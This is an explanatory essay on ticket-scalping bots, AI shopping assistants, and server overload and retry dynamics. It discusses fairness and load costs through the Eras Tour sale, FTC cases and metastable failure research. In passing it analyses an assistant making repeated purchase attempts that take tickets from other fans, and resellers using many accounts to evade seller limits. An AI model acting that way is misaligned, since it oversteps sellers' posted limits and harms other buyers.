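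A seller who blocks only half of bot attempts might also conclude that blocking hardly works, because most of the gain comes at higher blocking rates. Starting from 160,000 bot attempts, blocking half returns only 1,333 tickets to fans, while blocking 90% returns 5,143 and blocking 99% returns 7,615.

The example assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that fans don't react. If fans start trying on four devices each, they make 160,000 attempts and win back 3,000 of the 8,000 tickets. But a fan who still tries only once has a 3% chance instead of 5%, and the seller has 320,000 attempts to process instead of 200,000.

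The damage curve has a different shape when tickets are sold first come, first served. If every bot is faster than every person, each bot attempt takes one ticket, so damage rises in a straight line until 10,000 attempts take all 10,000 tickets. Damage is then five times as high as in the random draw with the same number of bot attempts.

### What resale gains and what the race wastes

Fans usually still get the tickets that bots take, but at a higher price. Leslie and Sorensen (2008), in *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, matched Ticketmaster's sales records for 103 rock concerts with resales on eBay and StubHub. Resale prices averaged 39% above face value. Buyers resold only 4% of tickets on those sites, though the share reached 17% for one event. Professional resellers lost money on about a quarter of the tickets they resold.

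The markup is a transfer from fans to resellers, which economists don't count as a loss to society. They do count a gain when a ticket moves from someone who would pay little for it to someone who would pay a lot. *Resale and Rent-Seeking* (Leslie and Sorensen, 2014) estimated that resale raised the total value of tickets to the people holding them by 5% on average. About a third of that increase was lost to the effort of getting underpriced tickets and the costs of reselling them, leaving a net gain of a little over 3%. An earlier version of the study, titled *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, had put the lost share at half.

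The net gain is small, and fans may get none of it. The 2008 draft found that resellers got most of the benefits, at the expense of people who attended the concerts. All of these estimates use data from before 2007. They also value a ticket by what someone would pay for it, so a student who would queue all night can count for less than a richer person who cares less about the concert.

Resellers' effort to get tickets is a different kind of loss, because it produces no extra seats. Economists analyse it as a Tullock contest, in which rivals compete for a prize worth *V* and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends *x* and everyone together spends *X*, another dollar is worth spending as long as *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² is greater than 1. With *n* equal rivals, *X* = *nx*, so each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the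 prize's value.

Two resellers competing for a $100,000 profit would thus spend $50,000 between them, and ten would spend $90,000, leaving each of the ten with an expected $1,000. Fans may pay the full markup even though the resellers keep very little of it.

Suppose resellers can make $100 on each ticket in a lottery that anyone may enter. They add attempts until the average attempt earns no more than it costs, much as boats keep joining an open fishery.

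| Cost of one bot attempt | Bot attempts | Tickets lost to bots | Resellers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 160,000 | 8,000 | $800,000 |
| $12.50 | 40,000 | 5,000 | $500,000 |
| $20 | 10,000 | 2,000 | $200,000 |
| $25 | 0 | 0 | $0 |

In every row, bot operators spend as much as the whole markup on the tickets their bots win. Some of that money is income for whoever sells the software, but the programmers who write it could have been making something useful. Fans waste time too. If each of the 40,000 fans waits an hour, they wait a combined four hours for every ticket on sale.

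### When ordinary buyers give up

Fans may stop trying if their chances get too small. Suppose a fan values the time spent trying at $10 and a ticket at $60 more than its price. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least one in six. With 10,000 tickets, that means no more than 60,000 attempts in total.

If the number of bots is fixed, fans leave gradually, because each one who gives up improves the odds for the rest. But if resellers can add attempts freely, new bots replace the fans who leave. When a bot attempt costs $17, all the fans stay and lose 3,200 tickets to bots. At $16, total attempts rise to 62,500, all the fans give up, and bots take all 10,000 tickets. The tipping point lies between these two prices, so a $1 drop in the cost of an attempt can roughly triple the number of tickets fans lose.

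Real fans differ in how much they want to go, which would make the change less abrupt. Resellers with all 10,000 tickets might also have to cut their prices. Still, fans who have given up may not notice when their chances improve, so the damage could last after the bots have gone. Fans showed no sign of giving up in the most famous ticket sale of recent years.

### The Taylor Swift sale of November 2022

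More than 3.5 million people registered in advance for tickets to Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, according to Ticketmaster's *The Taylor Swift Onsale Explained* (2022). Registration was meant to screen out bots. Ticketmaster then invited about 1.5 million people to buy and put the other 2 million on a waiting list, in what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) described as a lottery for access codes. Usually about 40% of invited fans buy tickets, averaging three each, so Ticketmaster could expect to sell about 1.8 million tickets.

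On 15 November, bots and fans without codes also came to the site. Ticketmaster counted 3.5 billion requests to its systems, four times its previous peak. It slowed some sales and postponed others to keep the site running. It estimated that about 15% of interactions had problems, and some fans lost tickets already in their baskets. It still sold more than 2 million tickets that day, then cancelled the sale to the general public. DW's *Taylor Swift calls out Ticketmaster over tour chaos* quotes the company's explanation that demand was extraordinary and too few tickets remained.

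The codes seem to have protected the tickets much better than the website. A bot without a code could not buy anything, but its requests still added to the load on the servers. Ticketmaster has not published how many of the requests came from bots, and it had an interest in blaming bots. Fans who keep reloading a page also send many requests, so the 3.5 billion requests can't be used as the number of attempts in the lottery formula.

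Ticketmaster also reported 90% fewer resale listings than after a typical sale. It published that figure two days after the sale, though, and resellers can list tickets later.

Some resellers did get through. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, alleging that it used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Swift concert that had a six-ticket limit (Claims Journal, *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits*, 2025). The payments news site PYMNTS reports that the firm allegedly made over $1.2 million by reselling 2,280 Swift tickets. That is only about 0.1% of the number sold on 15 November, but the figure covers just one firm.

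### Ten years of the BOTS Act

The FTC brought that case under the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The law bans getting around the technical measures ticket sellers use to enforce posted purchase limits or the order of purchases, so it can apply to people who buy by hand as well as to bots. According to Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory*, the UK banned using bots to exceed ticket limits in 2017, and the EU did so in 2022.

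For years the FTC rarely enforced the US law. It brought its first case in 2021, against three ticket brokers. ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies, reports that the judgment was for more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. The National Consumers League noted that the suit against Key Investment Group in August 2025 was only the second case in nearly a decade.

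That second case is much larger than the Swift figures suggest. According to Inside Retail's *FTC hits ticket resellers for manipulative practices*, the FTC alleges that the firm bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for $57 million, or about $150 each, and resold some of them for about $64 million. We can't work out its profit without knowing how many it resold.

Key Investment Group says it used ordinary web browsers and that the FTC is stretching a law against malicious software. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*, the company argues that anyone who buys more than four tickets or uses a second account could now be breaking the law. This goes too far, because a buyer breaks the law only by getting around a seller's controls, and buying five tickets where the seller allows six doesn't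 do that. The point about second accounts is stronger, since a couple who each use their own account to buy for the same group of friends may not know whether they have broken a rule.

In 2026 the FTC settled with another reseller, Elite Events, which it accused of evading ticket limits for more than 2,400 events. For one Metallica concert, the firm allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets at $50 to $270 each, then resold them for $100 to $400. The penalty was more than $10.7 million, but the firm and its owners must pay only $300,000 unless they lied about their finances. The settlement also permanently bars them from exceeding those limits.

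Resellers have paid only about 12% of the first penalty and will pay only about 3% of the other. With so few cases, a reseller might reasonably have treated the risk as a small cost of doing business. That risk may be growing, since the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau named the BOTS Act as an enforcement priority in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026).

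Relix's *StubHub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Settlement* notes that the FTC has also sued Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent company. Ticketmaster runs its own resale platform, and the National Consumers League says Key Investment Group sold tickets there. A company that earns fees when people resell tickets has less reason to stop resellers from buying them.

### Consoles and graphics cards

Resellers also use bots to buy scarce products, especially game consoles and graphics cards at launch. Walmart reported in December 2020 that it had blocked more than 20 million bot attempts in the first half hour of a November PlayStation 5 sale, or about 11,000 a second.

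Because the damage curve is concave, a filter that catches nearly all of those attempts may still leave a lot of damage. Walmart didn't say how many consoles it had or how many bots got through. But suppose it had 10,000 consoles to allot at random among 40,000 customers' attempts, and its filter missed 200,000 bot attempts, about 1% of all bot attempts. The bots would still get more than 8,000 consoles.

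Console bots usually harm each customer less than concert ticket bots do, because factories keep making consoles. Someone who misses out in November can buy one in spring, so they either wait a few months or pay the markup. Resellers also risk more by holding stock, since the markup disappears once supply catches up. The BOTS Act covers only tickets.

### Assistants that shop for one person

If an AI assistant makes one attempt to buy one ticket in place of its user's own attempt, the lottery still has 40,000 attempts and the other fans lose nothing, unlike when a reseller uses a fleet of bots.

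If the assistant makes ten attempts instead of one, and there are no other bots in the lottery, its user's chance of getting a ticket rises from 25% to about 94%, entirely at the expense of other fans. If all 40,000 fans have assistants that do this and each fan may keep only one ticket, everyone's chance is back to 25%, and the seller has 400,000 attempts to process.

When tickets go to whoever comes first, a sale can be unfair even if each fan makes only one attempt to buy. If 10,000 of 40,000 fans have assistants that buy the instant the sale opens, those fans get every ticket and the other 30,000 get none. No reseller is involved, but fans without an assistant are no better off than if a reseller had bought the tickets.

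Chopra (2025), in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, imagines two million assistants trying to buy Taylor Swift tickets at 10 am. A minute later the site has crashed and prices have jumped to $800. He suggests that assistants should exchange signals about what others plan to do, so that some choose a different day. This could help if another date has empty seats. If every date will sell out, coordination can prevent the crash but wouldn't let more people attend. A lottery open for a week would also prevent the crash, since nobody would gain from entering first.

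Sellers may not want assistants in their shops at all. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the order in August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that under US and Californian anti-hacking law, the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The ruling covered only the facts in that case and left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

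In September the appeals court again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The day before that filing, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. In December a federal judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

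A user's AI assistant probably doesn't break anti-hacking law by shopping on Amazon, but it may break Amazon's rules, and Amazon can try to block it.

Amazon's main objections, which do not concern scarce goods, are that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon says it has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm to its customers weak. Amazon also has its own AI agents, which gives it a commercial reason to keep rivals out.

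For scarce goods, the most important demand is that assistants identify themselves. A seller who knows which requests come from assistants, and for whom, can let each customer's assistant try once. But the seller can also use this information to block every assistant except its own. Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet.

### Caps, lotteries, auctions and charges

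A seller of scarce tickets can choose between several rules, and most of them depend on knowing who the buyers are.

| Rule | Effect on resellers | Cost to fans | What the seller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on tickets per buyer | They need more accounts | Large groups can't buy together | Which accounts belong to the same buyer |
| Lottery with one entry per person | Speed and repeated attempts don't help | Keen fans can lose to casual ones | Who each person is |
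| Auction | Little or no markup is left | Tickets cost about as much as on the resale market | Nothing about the buyers |
| Charge for each attempt | Extra attempts stop paying | Everyone pays, including those who get no ticket | How many fans will try and how large the markup is |

Resellers can get around ticket caps by using many accounts. According to the FTC's figures, Key Investment Group's 49 accounts bought an average of 5.6 tickets each and Elite Events' 75 accounts bought an average of 3.7, both below the limit of six. In practice, a cap on each account adds a small cost to each ticket a reseller buys. If an extra account costs a reseller $30, a cap of six adds $5 per ticket and a cap of two adds $15. The lower cap would also stop a family of four from buying together.

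A lottery with one entry per person removes the reason to be fast or to try repeatedly. But it still attracts resellers as long as they can sell what they win. The seller can fix that by limiting resale prices. In the earlier example, where an attempt costs $5, bots stop being profitable if the markup is capped at $20 or less. A complete ban on resale would go too far, because buyers sometimes fall ill or change their plans. Leslie and Sorensen found that 45% of resales came from people who were not professional resellers. According to Pearson, many economists would oppose even a price cap because of the benefits of resale.

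Auctions solve the problem most directly, since resellers can't make money on tickets that already cost what people will pay. If the price in the example goes up by $100, the seller or the artist collects an extra $1 million, and nobody wastes anything on bots. Ticketmaster had tried auctions by 2008. But artists often choose low prices on purpose. Leslie and Sorensen mention several possible reasons, including a full house, sales of recordings and merchandise, and fairness to fans with less money, which an auction would eliminate.

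Charging for each attempt to buy a ticket is no gentler on fans than raising the ticket price. If bots cost almost nothing to run, a $25 charge keeps them out in the example, but the 40,000 fans then pay $1 million in total. They would pay the same total if each of the 10,000 tickets cost $100 more, but with a charge per attempt, three-quarters of them pay and get nothing. Making the first attempt free would spare them, but the seller would then have to identify who is trying a second time.

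A thoroughly enforced ban suits resellers' bots better than a charge on their use. The slope test in Weitzman's 1974 paper favours a charge, because marginal damage falls as bot activity rises. But a charge is mainly useful when some amount of the activity is worth having and the regulator isn't sure how much. Here the best amount is close to zero, since fans with spare tickets can supply at least part of the resale market without bots.

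An assistant that shops for one person should make only one attempt per sale, stay within the seller's posted limits, and never buy for resale at a profit. A continuous penalty starting with the first attempt would be too strict. In the lottery without bots, an attempt gives the user a quarter of a ticket on average and takes a quarter from other fans. An assistant that gave other people's losses full weight would therefore see no net benefit in entering for a typical fan, even though that fan has as much right to a ticket as anyone else. From the second attempt on, the user takes more than an equal share.

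An assistant can't enforce this rule alone, because it has information only about its own purchases. A reseller with a thousand accounts could have the assistant on each account buy one ticket, and none of the assistants would have evidence of a bulk purchase. The developer has to look for such patterns across accounts, as ticket sellers already try to do.

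## Server overload from slow responses to lasting failure

A busy server gets slower long before it fails, but most of the slowdown comes in the last few percent of its capacity. In the simplest model of a queue,

mean response time = 1/(capacity − arrival rate)

A server with a capacity of 100 requests per second takes an average of 10 milliseconds to handle a request when no others are waiting. The last column of the table is the slope of everyone's total waiting time with respect to the arrival rate, minus the sender's own wait. This equals arrival rate/(capacity − arrival rate)².

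| Arrivals per second | Mean response time | Waiting that one more request adds for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| 90 | 100 milliseconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 seconds |

The damage is negligible over most of the range of load. The first 50 arrivals per second add 10 milliseconds to the response time, which nobody reading a web page would notice. The next 40 add 80 milliseconds, and the nine after that add 900. The curve is smooth, but a user who notices only delays above a tenth of a second would see something much like a jump at 90 arrivals per second.

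The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that most are quick to process and a few take much longer, and that nobody gives up waiting. If every request took exactly 10 milliseconds to process, the mean response time at 90 arrivals per second would be 55 milliseconds instead of 100, but response times would still climb steeply at the same arrival rates. The formula also gives long-run averages. At 99 arrivals per second, the queue takes several minutes to reach its average length, so a short burst does less harm than the table suggests.

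Above 100 arrivals per second, the queue keeps growing, as it does at a road bottleneck. At 110 per second, 600 requests are waiting after a minute, and a new request waits six seconds. If arrivals then drop to 90 per second, the queue clears in another minute. This is an ordinary flow harm, and the damage can last only if something else happens.

### Answers that nobody is waiting for

Most programs stop waiting for an answer after a set time, called a timeout. Suppose the timeout is five seconds and requests wait six seconds in the queue. Unless the server detects that these requests have timed out, it keeps processing them at its full rate of 100 a second. Its useful output, which engineers call goodput, is zero because every answer arrives after the client has stopped waiting.

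If those clients don't try again, the server recovers. Once arrivals drop to 90 requests a second, it takes ten seconds to bring the wait under five seconds. But many programs retry automatically. If they resend each failed request once, 180 requests arrive every second, the queue grows by 80 a second, and no answer ever arrives in time. People also send repeat requests when they keep reloading a page, as fans did in the Taylor Swift sale.

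Programmers use retries because they work well against random faults. If one request in 100 fails by chance, a single retry cuts the failure rate to one in 10,000 and adds only 1% to the traffic. But retries make overload worse, and a client may not be able to tell whether a request failed because of overload or a random fault.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, gave this kind of breakdown its name. A metastable failure is one that keeps itself going after its original cause has gone. In one of the paper's examples, a web application sends queries to a database and retries those that fail. Suppose the database can answer 300 queries a second, the application retries each failed query once, and users generate 280 queries a second. A failure then unfolds like this:

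1. Before anything goes wrong, the database runs at 93% of capacity and answers every query in time.
2. A network fault cuts it off for ten seconds. Queries pile up, and the application starts sending second copies.
3. The network comes back, and the backlog reaches the database together with the new queries. Answers take longer than the timeout.
4. Because new queries now time out as well, the application sends each of them twice. The database receives 560 queries a second and can answer 300.
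5. The network has been working for minutes and users want no more than before, but almost every query still fails.

The network fault only starts the overload, by creating a backlog. After that, timeouts cause retries and retries cause more timeouts, so the overload continues even after the network is repaired. Reducing demand from 280 queries to 200 doesn't end it either, because each query is sent twice, for a total of 400. The database recovers only if demand falls below 150.

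Below 150 queries a second, the system is stable because it can handle the load even if the application sends every query twice. Between 150 and 300, it is vulnerable. It works well until a disturbance pushes it into the metastable state, where it can remain at the same level of demand. Because of this hysteresis, the database may be either healthy or useless at 200 queries a second.

Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty because control engineers and hospital planners have long known similar problems. He has a point, since the Bangalore and Yokohama traffic studies also looked for a loss of capacity under crowding. Unlike delayed drivers, though, clients waiting on a slow server can add to the load by resending their requests.

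### How common these failures are

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found in the reports that companies publish after outages. It attributes at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade to such failures. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

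The researchers based these counts on their reading of reports that often leave out details, and they mark some cases as only plausible. According to Huang (2022), they searched over 600 reports to find 21 of the cases (the other came from inside Twitter), so most published incidents were of other kinds. The share among the worst AWS outages is more worrying, although it is based on only 15 outages.

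Companies could avoid the problem by staying in the stable range, but they would be paying for capacity they don't use. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 per second. When the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database and time out. The application never receives the answers, so it can't put them back into the cache. To be safe, an operator would have to limit traffic to 300 requests per second, leaving nine-tenths of the system's capacity unused. One database cluster in the survey did run at only 10% to 30% of capacity, and it recovered from a large surge by itself.

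### How sharp the tipping point is

The same researchers also caused metastable failures on purpose. They ran a replicated database under a steady load, with a client that gave up on a request after three seconds and retried up to four times. Then they briefly took away most of the main server's processor time.

| Normal load (requests per second) | Cut in processor time | Length of the cut | Result |
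|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovers |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Stays down |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovers |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovers |

In the second run, the client ended up sending about 20,000 requests a second, of which about 600 succeeded. A difference of two percentage points of processor time, or of one second, separated a brief disruption from an outage. These are four runs on one set-up, and the boundary might well move a little if someone repeated them. Still, an operator would have had no practical way to predict whether a given fault would cause an outage.

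In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, tried to predict the point at which overload becomes lasting failure. They simulated a server that could process ten requests a second and normally received five. Clients waited five seconds for a response and retried up to five times. Demand rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to five for half an hour. The server did not recover when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold only 35.

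The larger queue is much more dangerous, likely because it takes too long to clear. At ten requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so every client has left by the time its answer is ready. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. With the shorter queue, the server turns away more requests, but it answers the ones it accepts in time and catches up with a demand of five requests a second.

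The example also shows that spare capacity gives little protection. With five retries, one request can become six, so the server is certain to recover only if normal demand is below about 1.7 requests a second. Normal demand was well above that level, even though it left half the server's capacity unused.

Isaacs and colleagues first used a mathematical model that treats arrivals and processing times as random in the same way as the queue formula above. They found that it identified dangerous settings well but predicted exact numbers poorly, especially once retries multiplied. A more realistic test reproduced the failure, but with a 20% higher share of retries than in the simulation. They advise stress-testing the actual service before trusting any of these results.

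### Parts that recover at each other's expense

Retries are only one way for a failure to sustain itself. In the Twitter case, engineers deliberately put a busy service under peak load. Longer queues filled its memory, so the program spent more time clearing out old data (garbage collection), which left less time for requests and made the queues longer. The engineers then returned the load to its pre-test level, but the service recovered only after a restart.

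Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that such cases share a loop in which each part of the system takes sensible steps to restore itself but sets back another part by doing so. They prove that, in their model, a metastable failure requires such a loop, so a designer who can rule out these loops has ruled out the failure. They acknowledge that finding every loop in real software is harder.

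In the main example, a server can process 35 requests per time step and faces a steady demand of 30. A client program resends each unanswered request every four steps, with no limit on retries. Twenty unanswered requests therefore produce five retries per step, which use up the spare capacity. After a long enough surge, the server spends its time processing copies of requests it has already answered, while new requests wait and are resent, adding more copies.

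Farahbakhsh and colleagues think the order in which a server handles requests matters more than turning users away, which is how engineers usually respond. In their model, the failure disappears if the client waits longer after each failed attempt, or if the server keeps retries in a separate queue and handles new requests first. The second fix avoids the longer waits. If the database above handled new queries first, its capacity of 300 would be enough for all 280 of them. They would get answers in time and produce no retries, and the old copies would disappear.

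The paper also describes an incident that doesn't look like overload, in which the number of active servers at a large gaming platform kept swinging up and down.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that continued for about three hours after its trigger was fixed. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in AWS's automation deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in its northern Virginia region. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover when DynamoDB did.

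EC2 has a management program that must hold a current lease on a physical server before it can start a customer's machine there. The program needed DynamoDB to renew these leases, so they had been expiring for more than two and a half hours while DynamoDB was failing. At 2:25 the program began renewing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases to renew that the work timed out before it could finish, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this a "congestive collapse".

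The engineers had no procedure for this failure. At 4:14 they throttled incoming work and began restarting the program's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, but customers kept getting "request limit exceeded" errors because AWS did not fully lift the throttling until the afternoon.

Pass-or-fail health checks caused further trouble that morning. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, drop any machine that fails a check. New machines were going into service before their network settings had reached them, so healthy machines failed one check and passed the next. These alternating results overloaded the checking system, and automatic safeguards then took working capacity out of service. Engineers eventually switched those safeguards off.

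AWS has an interest in how people see the outage, but its account is detailed and unflattering. The account supports the loop of wasted work inside a system, but it doesn't mention customers' retries, so it can't show what clients did. Among other repairs, AWS promises to slow incoming work according to the length of the waiting queue. Network engineers worked out a similar rule about thirty years ago.

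### Slowing down without knowing the total

The internet had its own collapse in October 1986, when data between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Van Jacobson and Mike Karels investigated and found that the sending software needed new rules (Jacobson, *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, 1988). One familiar problem was that computers sent packets (small blocks of data) again while the originals were still waiting in a queue, which filled the network with copies.

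The changes went into TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. A TCP sender limits how many packets it may have in transit at once. While packets get through, it raises that limit by about one per round trip. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats this as congestion and halves the limit. After a serious loss, it cuts the limit to one packet, doubles it repeatedly until it reaches half its earlier value, and then goes back to adding one at a time.

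The lopsided rule moves senders toward equal shares of a link, even if they don't know its capacity or that other senders exist. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per round trip, and one sender has 80 in transit and another has 20. Each loses a packet and halves its number in transit, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip, so after 25 round trips they are at 65 and 35, which fills the link again. The next cycle brings them to 57.5 and 42.5, and the gap keeps halving with each cycle. If both had subtracted the same amount instead of halving, the gap would have stayed at 60.

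An assistant that can't see total activity is in the same position as a TCP sender, and a rule like this means its developer doesn't have to set a fixed share. But senders find the limit by repeatedly exceeding it, which is fine when a link loses a few packets but a poor method when exceeding the limit could cause a collapse.

### When everybody brakes at once

Routers originally dropped packets only when their queue was full. *Random Early Detection (RED) gateways* (Floyd, 1995) explains that this threshold rule led to "global synchronization", which reduced the total amount of data that got through.

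Suppose ten senders have ten packets each in transit on a link that carries 100. The queue fills, and all ten lose a packet at about the same time. Each sender halves the number of packets it has in transit, so traffic drops to 50 and half the link is idle. They then increase their traffic at the same pace and all reach the limit again five round trips later.

*Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1993) proposed warning senders earlier and at random. Once the router's average queue length passes a first threshold, the router drops or marks each arriving packet with a small probability that rises with that average. Above a second threshold, it drops or marks every packet. In the example, perhaps one sender gets an early warning and halves its rate, and traffic falls from 100 to 95 instead of 50.

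Random early detection mixes thresholds with a gradual rule. Between its two thresholds, it works like a penalty on each packet that rises with congestion, so a sender with ten times as many packets can expect ten times as many warnings. The warnings are random so that senders don't all slow down at once, as they would if a steadily rising penalty hit everyone at the same moment. However, the thresholds and probabilities are hard to choose, and many operators never turned the method on.

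Rate limits on web services can create the same waves. Suppose a service with a capacity of 100 requests a second gives each client a quota that resets at the start of every minute, and clients that have been waiting all send at once. If 5,400 requests arrive at the top of the minute, the average wait is 27 seconds. With a five-second timeout, nine out of ten would fail and come back as retries. If the same requests were spread at random over the minute, they would arrive at 90 a second, and the average response would take a tenth of a second. Charapko (2024) describes a case without a quota, in which code on every active client ran a resource-intensive task once a day, on the same timer, and stopped a healthy database.

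The usual fix is for each client to add a random delay, called jitter. Jitter matters most after a failure, because clients that failed together will otherwise retry together. Doubling the wait after each attempt doesn't prevent this by itself, since a thousand clients that all wait one second, then two, then four will still retry at the same time.

### Retry budgets and refusals

Huang and colleagues prove that a system always recovers if normal demand stays below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which a failure can multiply the work. For the database with a capacity of 300 queries a second, and with retries as the only thing that multiplies work, the formula gives:

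| Retry rule | Most queries sent per query wanted | Stable up to (queries per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry until it works | No limit | No stable range |
| Up to two retries | 3 | 100 |
| One retry | 2 | 150 |
| Retries limited to 10% of queries | 1.1 | 273 |
| No retries | 1 | 300 |

The fourth row is a retry budget. Each client counts its own traffic and sends at most one retry for every ten original queries. In normal times, when one query in 100 fails, the budget doesn't block any retries. During an outage, when almost every query fails, it blocks nearly all of them. The budget has little downside and raises the upper limit of the stable range from 150 to 273, though demand of 280 would still be slightly too high.

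The main advantage of this rule is that a client can apply it using only its own records. But every layer of software has to follow it. If an AI agent attempts a task up to three times, and each attempt calls a tool that tries three times through a library that also tries three times, a single query can become 27, even though three tries seems modest to the programmer of each layer.

A server can shed load by refusing some requests immediately so that it can answer the rest in time. Operators did this in over half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. If shedding starts early, it only has to keep the queue short, as the 35-request limit does in the AWS simulation. Shedding that starts late has to bring the load below the stable limit, which is lower than the server's capacity, and operators can't tell how much to shed if they don't know how much retries multiply the work. This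 may be why so many of these outages lasted for hours and ended with restarts.

### What an AI agent can do as a client

An agent calling a service knows how long its own requests took and which ones failed, but not the server's capacity, the length of its queue or how many other clients there are.

Response time is the earliest of these signals. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* credits Vegas, Brakmo and Peterson's 1994 version of TCP, with the idea of treating rising delay as a sign of congestion before any packets are lost. The idea was controversial at the time, but later methods such as Google's BBR built on it.

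In the simple queue model, the marginal damage can be calculated from response times. If a request takes an average of *s* seconds on an idle server and *R* seconds now, one more request adds a total of *R*(*R*/*s* − 1) seconds to everyone else's waiting time. With *s* = 10 milliseconds and *R* = 100 milliseconds, that is 0.9 seconds, as in the first table. Suppose an agent fetches 1,000 pages from this server, slowly enough not to change the load itself. Other users would wait a total of 20 seconds longer if responses take 20 milliseconds, 15 minutes longer if they take 100 milliseconds, and more than a day longer if they take one second.

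This supports a continuous penalty that rises steeply with delay. An agent could apply the penalty to the waiting it causes, and postpone the 1,000 pages until the penalty is small. Agents can often wait, for example when compiling a report for tomorrow. The formula is only a rough guide, because large services run on many machines, response times include the trip across the network, and some requests are slow even on an idle server. Comparing each response time with the agent's own record for similar requests would partly correct for these problems.

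Near collapse, the penalty is not enough, and an agent also needs firm limits. The delay it sees reflects the queue as it was a moment ago, and after a collapse its requests add to the load but get nothing back.

| Signal | What it probably means | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Responses get slower | The queue is growing | Send less, and put off what can wait |
| A request times out | Overload or a network fault | Wait for a random time, doubling the range after each failure, and retry only within a budget |
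| The server refuses and names a waiting time | The server is at its limit | Wait that long, plus a random extra |
| Many requests fail in a row | A lasting failure | Stop, and test with a single request now and then |

A refusal is more useful than a timeout because the client learns what went wrong. A web server can refuse a request with the standard code 429, "Too Many Requests", and include how long to wait before retrying. After a timeout, the client can't tell whether the server received the request. If the request was a purchase, retrying may buy the item twice.

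Ordinary code should set the random waits rather than the language model, because some models in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment ignored the numbers meant to spread them out. A developer with many copies of an assistant can also give them one shared retry budget for each service, so that 10,000 assistants don't each have to detect the same outage.

None of this protects a server from clients that don't cooperate. A TCP sender that never halves its sending rate takes over the link from those that do, and an assistant that retries aggressively may well finish its user's job first. The server therefore needs its own limit on each customer's requests, preferably one that tightens gradually and resets at different times for different customers.

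## What crawlers and AI agents cost websites

A program that downloads a web page adds to the website's bandwidth bill and server load. The bill grows roughly in proportion to requests, but the load may do no visible harm until the site suddenly slows down or goes offline.

*What just happened to TheNumbers.com should worry us all* (Follows, 2026) reports that one crawler, a program that works through websites page by page, downloaded 73 terabytes in a month from Read the Docs, a non-profit that hosts software manuals. This cost Read the Docs over $5,000, or about $70 a terabyte. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that the median homepage in its study was 158 kilobytes. At $70 a terabyte, sending a page of that size costs about a thousandth of a cent, and each further download in the month adds the same amount.

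The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has had both kinds of damage. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting images for AI models. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users. The foundation can normally handle such surges, but bots were already using part of its spare capacity.

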